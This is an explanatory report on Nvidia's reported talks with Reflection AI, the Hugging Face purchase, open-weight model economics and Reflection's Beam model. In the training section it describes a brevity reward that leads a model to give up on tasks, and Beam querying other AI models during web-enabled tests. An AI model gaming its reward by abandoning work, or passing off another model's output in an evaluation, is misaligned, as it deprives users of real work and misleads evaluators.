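# Nvidia's move into owning open-weight model developers: the Reflection AI talks, Hugging Face and the conflict with chip customers

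## What are open-weight models, and where does Nvidia fit in?

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models that anyone can download. Five weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, a US start-up that builds such models, or to increase its $800 million investment in the company. Commentators concluded that Nvidia wants to own AI models as well as make the chips they run on.

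### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps, over a huge body of text, to improve the model's predictions.

The finished weights are files that a developer can copy like any others. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each piece of text. That saves computation but not memory, since all the weights have to be loaded, so running R1 at a useful speed takes a server with several GPUs.

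An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Within the terms of the licence, a company can run the model on machines it owns or rents, train it further on its own data (fine-tuning) and inspect its workings. It can also keep its data in-house, which matters for material it cannot send to an outside service. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) describes one such use, with private source code. The developer gives up a good deal of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model after its release. Users can also fine-tune away its built-in safeguards.

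The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers. Users send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their main models this way. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the developer charges for access and decides what information to offer and which ways of adapting the model to allow. It can also change the price or retire the model, and customers have no copy to keep using.

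"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. An open-weight release need not include the training data or the code.

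### Following the money for one request

Suppose a company wants a summary of a long document. It sends a model 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate, and gets 1,000 tokens back.

If it uses a closed model, it pays the developer by the token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports list prices from July 2026. Anthropic then charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, so the request would cost 15 cents, with 10 cents for sending the document and 5 cents for receiving the summary. The same request to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would cost 8 cents.

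Anthropic uses part of those 15 cents to pay for the compute that produced the answer, which it largely rents from cloud companies. The rest goes towards training the next model, salaries and any profit. The cloud company bought its servers months or years earlier, and if they contain Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia earned its money from that purchase. Nvidia takes no cut of the 15 cents, but its sales depend indirectly on such requests because cloud companies order more chips when they expect more requests. If the cloud company runs the request on a custom AI chip of its own design, such as Google's TPU, Nvidia earns nothing from it.

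Suppose the company downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself. Unless the licence sets a fee, the model's developer receives nothing. The company instead pays monthly for a server, whether or not requests arrive. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, at roughly $15,000 a month, enough to run a model with 70 billion parameters. At 15 cents a request, that sum would buy 100,000 summaries from Claude Fable 5, or one every 26 seconds. Below that volume, the closed model is cheaper even if the company counts only hardware costs, and a 70-billion-parameter model of that generation is far weaker than Fable 5. The company must also pay people to install, test and maintain its system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* describes open weights as replacing the API bill with bills for compute, engineering and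 evaluation.

Many users of open-weight models avoid all this by paying somebody else to run the model. The developer may offer this service, but so may any other firm with GPUs, because everyone has the same files. This competition limits the price. Taboga observes that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge to serve R1, whereas a single vendor sets the price of a closed model. On the July 2026 price list, the summary costs just under 2 cents with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, and 4.5 cents with Kimi K3, a larger one from its rival Moonshot AI. Prices per token somewhat understate the cost of using Kimi K3, because it writes at length before it answers. Its rates were 70% below Fable 5's, but a full run of one standard set of tests cost only 57% less.

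All these routes require someone to pay for hardware, and Nvidia has a chance of earning that money. The developer's margin is less secure. A developer that gives its weights away has to make money from something others cannot copy, such as a hosting service or, as Reflection AI plans, fitting models to a client's data. Hosting requires computing capacity as well as a good model. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Large groups such as Alibaba are better placed because they can give a model away and make money from the cloud services and other products around it.

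*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, found that open models served the cheap, high-volume part of the market, while closed models handled more valuable tasks at higher prices. Olson (2026), in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race*, reported for the news site Axios that open-weight models have at times accounted for most of the use on such platforms. But Olson's sources among AI executives and analysts said these models made up a small share of corporate use, where customers spend far more. Counts of tokens or downloads therefore overstate the income that open-weight models bring their developers.

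### Nvidia's revenue and its buyers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier. Data-centre products, meaning GPUs and the processors, networking equipment and software that go with them, brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total. The gross margin was 74.8%, so about 75 cents of each dollar remained after the direct cost of the products. At this rate, Nvidia's revenue equals the price of Hugging Face about every ten days. Nvidia also publishes its own models and sells some software licences, but most of its revenue comes from hardware.

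Since May 2026 Nvidia has split its data-centre revenue into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" covers specialised AI data centres across industries and countries. In the October quarter Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and the other group $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the second group had almost tripled in a year.

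The most visible buyers are cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, as well as younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs. Governments buy for national AI programmes, which the industry calls "sovereign AI". Banks, drug makers, carmakers and other businesses buy systems for their own buildings or rent them.

AI developers are harder to identify in Nvidia's figures. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 says that they use its products largely in cloud companies' data centres, in which case the cloud company places the order. The results release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* shows that Anthropic gets its Nvidia capacity this way, and Olson reports that Reflection AI rents Nvidia servers from Nebius and SpaceX. There may also be another intermediary, because the "direct customers" in Nvidia's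 accounts include distributors and the manufacturers that build its chips into servers, who may not be the final users.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that investors put more than $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes on compute (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, Fortune). That would put start-ups' spending on compute at about $280 billion, though not all of it goes to Nvidia. Kress has also been interim chief executive since November, when Nvidia announced the resignation of its co-founder Jensen Huang (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

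Several of Nvidia's largest chip buyers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, build models themselves. If Nvidia owned a model developer, it would be selling chips to that developer's competitors.

### Four ties between a chip maker and a model developer

News reports tend to conflate deals that give Nvidia very different amounts of control. The table lists them from least control to most.

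| Tie | What the chip maker gets | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Payment for chips or systems | The price, quantity and delivery dates of its own products, but nothing inside the developer |
| Minority stake | Some of the developer's shares, too few for control | Nothing alone; it has votes in proportion to its shares, plus any board seat or veto in the investment contract |
| Acqui-hire | Many of the developer's staff and a licence to its technology | What those people build next; the old company survives and runs what is left |
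| Full ownership | The whole company, with its staff, technology and contracts | What to train, whether to publish the weights and which chips to support, within the law and its existing contracts |

Chip sales can involve close cooperation. Nvidia's engineers work with Anthropic's so that future chips will suit Anthropic's models, but Anthropic remains free to run those models on other hardware. Nvidia's leverage as a supplier is commercial, since it can decide which customers receive chips first when they are scarce.

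The influence from a minority stake is the hardest to judge from outside, because it depends on contract terms that private companies rarely publish. Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection AI is a minority stake, as are many of its other investments in young companies. At the end of April 2026, Nvidia had $43.4 billion of non-marketable securities on its balance sheet, which are holdings that do not trade on an exchange. An investor that also supplies a start-up's most important input may well have more influence than its votes alone provide. But the start-up's board can still take money from others, buy rival chips or turn down an offer for the company.

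In an acqui-hire, the buyer mainly wants the team. It gets the team's knowledge and the right to use what the team has made, while the old company keeps its legal existence, its remaining shareholders and any contracts it did not hand over. The old company could keep publishing models, but without many of the people who built the earlier ones.

Nvidia can dictate a company's decisions only if it owns the company outright. The Hugging Face agreement would give it that control, although Hugging Face is mainly a platform for other people's models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that users of the site would not have to use Nvidia's hardware and that the site would continue to support other makers' chips. A minority shareholder could not make this promise because it could not force the company to keep it. As the owner, Nvidia could enforce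 the promise, but it could also change the policy later.

If Nvidia bought Reflection AI, it could decide whether to release the company's next model with open weights, under what licence, and with software for which chips, but it could not take back copies of earlier models that people had already downloaded.

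## What was reported about Nvidia and Reflection AI in October 2026?

On Saturday 10 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection AI or to invest more in it, citing people with direct knowledge of the talks. Constantin (2026) relayed the report for the technology site The Next Web in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, writing that the talks were at an early stage and could still fall apart, but that the two sides could reach an agreement in the coming weeks. Reflection had released its first open-weight model, Beam, on Monday 5 October.

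Neither company confirmed the talks. The first version of Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) said that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that neither company had answered questions sent outside business hours. In an update dated 11 October, Reuters reported that Reflection had declined to comment and Nvidia had still not replied. The lack of comment is weak evidence either way, since companies commonly refuse to discuss both real negotiations and false rumours.

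### Did the talks include a purchase?

Bloomberg's own source, one person familiar with the matter, said that Nvidia was in early talks to increase its investment in Reflection or offer it computing power, and that the two sides had not agreed terms, according to Constantin's summary. The *Financial Times* listed both possibilities too, along with an outright purchase and an acqui-hire, neither of which Bloomberg's source mentioned.

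The two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's source may have known about only part of the talks, or may have described the outcome that seemed most likely at the time. Anonymous sources can also have an interest in what gets reported. A shareholder in Reflection benefits if other bidders hear that the company may be for sale, while someone worried about regulators would rather describe the talks as being about an investment.

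The *Financial Times* and Bloomberg both reported that Nvidia was discussing more money or computing power for Reflection, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. Only the *Financial Times* reported that a purchase was an option. Its report still deserves weight because it cited several people, while Bloomberg cited one. Later summaries have blurred the difference between the two reports. Mark (2026), in the blog post *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, attributes the whole range of options to both outlets, which makes the purchase look better supported than it is.

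### How Nvidia came to invest $800 million

Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection AI is the best-documented figure in the story, and all of it appears to date from a single $2 billion funding round in October 2025. The Information's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* reported the amount and described it as by far the largest contribution of any investor. Keegan's *Nvidia backs Reflection AI in $2 billion fundraising round* gave the same figure.

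In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025) described a $1 billion round at a valuation of more than $4.5 billion, with Nvidia contributing $500 million. This was almost certainly an earlier stage of the round announced in October, so a combined total of $1.3 billion for Nvidia by the end of October would probably count the same money twice. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding*, which covered the October announcement, gave Reflection's previous round as $130 million. The investment firms 1789 Capital and DST, which Bloomberg Law named as investors in September, were also among the investors in October.

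Sources disagree about whether Nvidia led the round. WSGR, the law firm that advised Reflection, says Nvidia did, but The Information says Nvidia avoided the title of lead investor. This has some practical importance because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often takes a board seat. No published account says whether Nvidia has a board seat, a veto or a right to match other offers for the company.

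Reflection raised money again in 2026. In March, Khanna reported for Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion. The round probably closed in April, though accounts conflict. Reflection AI's news page lists an April CNBC interview with its chief executive, Misha Laskin, under a headline in which he confirms that the round had closed, and Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, describes the interview the same way. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, also reports that the round closed in April, at $2.5 billion. But Reuters wrote in October that Laskin had told CNBC in that interview that the company "was raising" the money.

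There is no report that Nvidia took part in the round. Riley writes that the *Financial Times* put Nvidia's total investment at $800 million, the same amount Nvidia had invested a year earlier. To keep its percentage of the company unchanged, Nvidia would have had to invest about $250 million more, bringing its total to over $1 billion. So unless the newspaper was repeating an old number, Nvidia probably stayed out of the round or invested too little to change the rounded figure.

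These figures allow a rough estimate of the stake. de Sa-Mota (2025), in *AI Daily*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the $8 billion valuation of October 2025 included the new money. Nvidia's $800 million therefore bought about 10% of Reflection. The $25 billion valuation of 2026 was "pre-money", meaning that it left out the cash the company was about to receive. After $2.5 billion of new investment, the company was worth $27.5 billion on paper. If Nvidia bought no more shares, its part shrank to

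10% × 25 / 27.5 ≈ 9.1%,

with a paper value of about $2.5 billion. The true percentage could differ by a few points. New shares for employees would reduce it. If Nvidia bought its first $500 million of shares at the lower September valuation, it would be higher, at roughly 11% or 12%. On any of these assumptions Nvidia is a long way from control.

### What each option would give to whom

No source has reported a price for an **outright purchase**. At the valuation of the last round, the roughly 91% of Reflection that Nvidia does not own would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. Nvidia would also take on Reflection's bills. According to Riley, Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for capacity in a Memphis data centre, and to buy another $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius. The SpaceX data centre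 runs on Nvidia systems, so Nvidia would be paying to use its own chips.

Reflection's other investors would get very different returns at that price. Those who bought shares in October 2025, when the company was valued at $8 billion, would get back about three times their money. Those who invested in 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion, would only break even about six months later and would have reason to hold out for more. Employees would normally receive money for the shares they already own. What happens to shares they have yet to earn is usually negotiated, and buyers often use those shares to keep people from leaving.

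A **larger stake** would change much less. If Nvidia invested another $5 billion at the last valuation, it would own about 23% of the company, with more votes but still no control. If Reflection issued new shares, it would receive the cash, and the other investors would each own a smaller part of a better-funded company. If Nvidia bought existing shares instead, the money would go to the sellers. Staff would keep the same employer and could sell some of their shares only if the deal included an offer to buy them.

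The reports are vaguest about the offer of chips or computing power, which could mean a sale on easy terms, rented capacity that Nvidia pays for, or chips in exchange for shares. Riley, summarizing the *Financial Times* report, described it as a possible addition to a larger stake, while Bloomberg's source described it as an alternative to one.

Reflection's finances suggest why this could matter as much as cash. At $150 million a month, the SpaceX contract alone would use up Nvidia's $800 million in a little over five months. The full contract is worth up to $6.3 billion, more than the roughly $4.6 billion that FutureSearch estimates Reflection has raised in total. FutureSearch also estimates that the company spends $2 billion to $3 billion a year on compute, and concludes that it will have to raise large sums repeatedly.

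Supplying compute would extend an existing arrangement for Nvidia. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026), Nvidia is both an investor in Reflection and the maker of the chips Reflection rents under the SpaceX contract. More compute would help Reflection's researchers train their next model, but it would not pay them or their investors. Paying Nvidia in shares would dilute the other shareholders just as a cash investment would.

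The *Financial Times* identified a legal advantage for only one option, an **acqui-hire**, which might avoid a lengthy regulatory review. Nvidia has made a similar deal before. Riley writes that in December 2025 the chip start-up Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia for a reported $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior executives moved to Nvidia, while Groq kept running its cloud business. Constantin adds that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid antitrust review.

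Reflection's investors would keep their shares, and their return would depend on the size of the licence fee and how much of it the company paid out. As a shareholder, Nvidia would be entitled to part of any payout. Employees who moved to Nvidia would negotiate their own terms, and those who stayed would need a new plan for the company.

Reflection would have more trouble finding that plan than Groq, which had a cloud business to continue. Reflection would keep its client contracts and Beam, whose weights anyone can already download. It would also still owe SpaceX $150 million a month, unless Nvidia took over the contract or SpaceX agreed to end it. An acqui-hire would therefore probably have to include an arrangement for the compute contracts, or a licence fee large enough to cover them.

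### What has happened since

By 5 December 2026, eight weeks after the *Financial Times* report, no news had emerged of a signed deal or a breakdown in the talks. Mark's blog post of 30 November only repeats the October reports and links to a Bloomberg story that *The Star*, a Malaysian newspaper, carried on 12 October. The last firm information about the talks therefore dates from 10 to 12 October, when the two sides had agreed nothing.

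The "coming weeks" in which an agreement was possible have passed, which makes a quick purchase less likely than it seemed in October. Nvidia announced its agreement to buy Hugging Face, and a purchase costing about twice as much would be hard to keep out of the news. The lack of news is weaker evidence about the smaller options. Reflection is a private company and need not publish its shareholders. Nvidia already holds tens of billions of dollars of investments in private companies, so a further few hundred million for Reflection would be easy to miss in Nvidia's accounts. The two companies could also have agreed on a supply of chips without announcing it.

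The lack of news also doesn't show that the talks have failed. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* didn't report until the end of January that the negotiations had broken down, after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). The trouble took four months to become public, and that deal had gone much further than the reported talks with Reflection.

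Nvidia's change of chief executive in November may also have slowed any talks, since an interim successor may take longer to approve a purchase of this size. No report connects Huang's departure with Reflection.

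## What is Reflection AI, and how good is its model?

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in 2024, after working at Google DeepMind. Antonoglou, now Reflection's chief technology officer, was a founding engineer at DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, the program that defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. When the company introduced itself in March 2025, it said its goal was "superintelligence", meaning an autonomous system that could do most of the mental work people do on computers (Reflection AI, 2025).

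### From coding agents to open weights

Reflection AI's early product, an agent called Asimov, was much narrower. It answered questions about a company's software and was sold to companies with large engineering teams. An engineer could ask how the login system worked and get an explanation that cited particular lines of code, past changes or chat messages. Asimov ran inside the customer's own cloud account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the code never had to leave it. Customers bought annual licences.

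In October 2025 the company announced that it would build large open-weight models. Its announcement, *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, compared them to Linux and the internet's protocols, which anyone can adapt and build into other systems. It also disclosed the $2 billion funding round to which Nvidia contributed $800 million. According to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*, the company planned to publish the weights, keep its datasets and full training pipeline private, and earn money from businesses and governments.

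Investors valued Reflection at $8 billion in that round and at $25 billion, before new money, by April 2026, when it had still not published an open-weight model. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection had about 230 employees in July, or roughly $109 million of the April valuation per employee. Reflection had been promising a model for "later this year" since February. In August, FutureSearch forecast a 50% chance that the release would slip past 25 January 2027. Reflection released Beam three months before that date.

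### What Reflection plans to sell

Reflection AI plans to earn money by making its models work inside organisations. It describes an offer with three layers around the open model. The first is open-source software that comes in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and includes recipes for customising the model and running agents. The second, the "AI factory", covers the machines that run this software at full scale and their operation. In the third, Reflection would build applications for particular clients and connect them to the clients' existing systems.

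This resembles Asimov's business on a larger scale. A ministry that isn't allowed to send its documents to an outside API could get a service that runs on machines it controls. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies when Beam was announced. In South Korea, it has a partnership with Shinsegae, a retail group best known for its department stores.

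This work brings in money that a rival host of the same model cannot easily take, but it also needs engineers for each client and a lot of hardware. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling that hardware. Huang spent years calling data centres full of GPUs "AI factories", and each one that Reflection builds will need chips.

### How Reflection trained Beam

Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026 but did not publish the weights until 16 October. In between, selected users could try an early version through a waitlist. When the *Financial Times* reported Nvidia's talks on 10 October, outsiders could not yet download the model or test it freely.

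Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It handles only text, as the newsletter Turing Post notes, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 501 gigabytes. That is a quarter less than DeepSeek R1's weights, but still enough to require a server with several GPUs.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of computation as six operations per active parameter per token:

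6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to the total takes two, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with others in the text, which takes a lot of computation when texts are long. It also leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and everything after pretraining. It counts only useful arithmetic, which is well below what the hardware could do. Spread over 6,144 GPUs and four weeks, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations come to about 220 trillion per second for each GPU, roughly a tenth of a GB300's theoretical speed at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

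For Beam, the largest omission is reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Reflection ran this stage for four weeks on 10,500 GB300s, so it took at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as pretraining. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, using an average of at most about four minutes of GPU time on each. Estimating the number of operations would require knowing the average length of an attempt.

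The practice tasks also needed ordinary processors. An agent learning to write software has to run its code, so Reflection gave it sandboxes, isolated computing environments where mistakes do no damage. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, counting experiments and evaluations. At the peak, these required 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters at Google and Amazon, which also develop their own models.

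Reflection used this stage to make Beam brief by reducing the reward whenever the model used unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.1 points for every 10,000 tokens it uses. A hard task takes 50,000 tokens, and at first the model solves it 30% of the time. Its average score for trying is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it does better by stopping at once and scoring zero. If the model practises until it succeeds 90% of the time, trying earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is better than giving up. This is consistent with Antonoglou's account of Reflection's solution. He said that with enough reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve the task and stay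 brief.

Beam also picked up skills that Reflection had not set out to teach. It got better at browsing the web, although none of its practice tasks involved browsing. When it had web access, it began to query other AI models and use text-recognition tools to read documents. These skills are useful in an agent, but they make any test with web access harder to interpret, since some of the answers may come from another developer's model.

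### The SpaceX and Nebius contracts

The two main training runs used about 11 million GPU-hours in total. At $10 per GPU-hour, a deliberately high guess, they would have cost about $110 million, which is less than Reflection owes SpaceX for one month.

Reflection signed the SpaceX contract on 22 June 2026. Reports describe the total as "up to" $6.3 billion, so Reflection may pay less. The full amount equals 42 monthly payments of $150 million, which fits a period from July 2026 to December 2029. Reflection signed the Nebius contract, worth more than $1 billion, on 14 July.

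Commitments of this size make sense only if Reflection expects to use much more compute than it did for Beam, for experiments, larger models and serving customers. If customers are slow to come, the $2.5 billion Reflection raised in the spring would cover less than 17 months of payments to SpaceX. That gives Nvidia a strong position in any negotiation over a larger stake.

### Beam's scores

In October, Reflection published scores on two well-known programming tests. One of them, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands, from administering a computer system to training a small model. One task is to train a model under 150 megabytes that predicts ratings from Yelp reviews and reaches a set accuracy on reviews it has not seen. The agent gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check. Beam scored 80.1% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3%, a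 gap of about seven tasks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. For each one, the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Beam scored 80.9%, against 77.6% for Inkling, an open-weight model from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

Reflection said Beam was competitive with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks. It also claimed that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the inference compute, though it called this an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. Zhipu released a newer model, GLM-5.3, on 4 September, a month before Reflection unveiled Beam, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models.

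Developers' own scores depend heavily on how they run a test. Vals AI's independent leaderboard, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), gives Kimi K3 80.9%, more than seven points below the figure for the same benchmark in Reflection's table. Comparing that score with Reflection's 80.1% for Beam would wrongly make the two models look level. Vals AI gives 67.8% for GLM-5.2, 71.5% for GLM-5.3 and only 47.6% for Inkling, which had come within four points of Beam on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI has no score for Beam, and by October it had replaced the benchmark with a newer version and stopped running the old one on new models.

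The clearest outside evidence is much less favorable to Beam. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on long professional assignments where they must work out for themselves what needs doing. The healthcare version includes clinical, pharmacy and insurance work, and the finance version includes banking, credit and investing. The table includes Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Healthcare | Finance |
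|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 0.4% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 0.4% | 0% |

The open models' healthcare scores are too low to rank them precisely. Nearly all the scores on that test are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests about 250 attempts per model. If so, Beam succeeded three times and Kimi K3 ten. Work from a low-scoring model may still be useful. Surge AI passes an attempt in the tax version of the test only if it scores at least 95% on the marking criteria, and the other versions may be as strict.

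The finance results are harder to dismiss. The scores move in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests 400 attempts per model. If so, Beam completed 6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 50. Antonoglou had told Marshall that Beam compared favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although Surge AI tested a version of the DeepSeek model labelled 1017, which may be newer than the one he meant.

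Beam's poor result in finance suggests that its strengths carry over badly to other office work, which matters because Reflection wants to sell to banks and ministries. The result does not refute Beam's coding scores, since Reflection built the model mainly for coding and agent work. The token penalty is one possible cause, because models do better on long assignments if they keep working. Antonoglou denies that brevity hurt the model's performance, and only a comparison with a version of Beam trained without the penalty could show whether it did.

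Beam scored higher than Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra on both tests, so Reflection's team could improve on Nvidia's models. But the tests suggest that the team has not caught up with the leading Chinese developers.

### Does using fewer tokens make Beam cheaper?

Reflection's commercial case for Beam is based on the cost of a finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. A model priced at $2 per million tokens costs 2 cents per task if it uses 10,000 tokens, while a model at half that price costs 3 cents if it uses 30,000.

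Vals AI's measurements show that a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. Kimi K3 costs more per token than GLM-5.2, but on Terminal-Bench it used about a third as many tokens and cost 34 cents per task, compared with 43 cents for GLM-5.2. However, using fewer tokens doesn't always make a model cheaper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used almost three times as many tokens as Kimi K3 but cost 10 cents per task, and it scored 74.5%. MiMo V2.6 Flash, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, used even more tokens but cost 2 cents per task, and it scored 76.4%.

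If Beam needed 250,000 tokens a task, about as many as Kimi K3, its price would have to average just 40 cents per million tokens, including input tokens, to match DeepSeek's 10 cents a task. Reflection had not set a price for its own hosted service when it released the weights, and the service was free during a public test. Other hosts, such as the US company Baseten, set their own prices.

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, said early results suggested that Beam was one of the most token-efficient open models at its level of intelligence. The level matters because a weaker model can be efficient and still fail at harder tasks. Reflection's own chart of scores against tokens leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency.

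Reflection also estimates the compute for each token from the active parameters alone, which leaves out the memory needed to hold all 501 billion parameters. A busy cloud service can spread the cost of that memory over many users, so it can benefit much more from Beam's design than a single company running the model for a few staff.

### Other Western open-weight models

On 15 October, the day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable US open-weight model to date. By the developers' own scores, neither model matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

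Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion active parameters, so it needs about 1.8 times as much computation per token as Beam. But it had a price from the start, with four hosts on OpenRouter listing it at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At those rates, summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs about 1.7 cents, slightly less than with GLM-5.2.

Reflection chose Apache 2.0 for Beam, a common software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work without paying. Meta's licence is more restrictive. Products built on Meta's model must display the model's name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. Apache 2.0 makes Beam attractive to cautious corporate lawyers, but it also lets Amazon or Google host Beam without paying Reflection.

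Reflection also competes with US and European developers. Arcee, a small US developer, offers Trinity-Large-Thinking, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time, according to VentureBeat. In August, Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer for customers who want to run a model on a single machine. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for private, local use, and it has the same Apache licence as Beam. Thinking Machines Lab has followed Inkling with Inkling 2 Small, which scored 14.3% on Surge AI's finance test, nearly ten times Beam's result. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, also scored higher than Beam. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Surge AI's rankings do not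 include Ergo.

Beam alone can hardly justify a price of $25 billion, because it has many alternatives and a buyer could download it for free. Anyone paying that much for Reflection is betting on its next models and on a team that released a model of this size a year after announcing its plan.

### Safety testing and what Reflection cannot take back

When Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, the model was still going through final evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The weights came out eleven days later. FutureSearch reports that in August the White House finalised an exemption from security review for open-weight models. The exemption leaves more of the responsibility with the developer.

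The waitlist gave Reflection some control, because a company that runs a model itself can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close a user's account. It can also withdraw the model if testers find something dangerous. Reflection can still do all this on its hosted service, but not with a copy on someone else's server. The safeguards on that copy are the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests and any filters its new operator adds.

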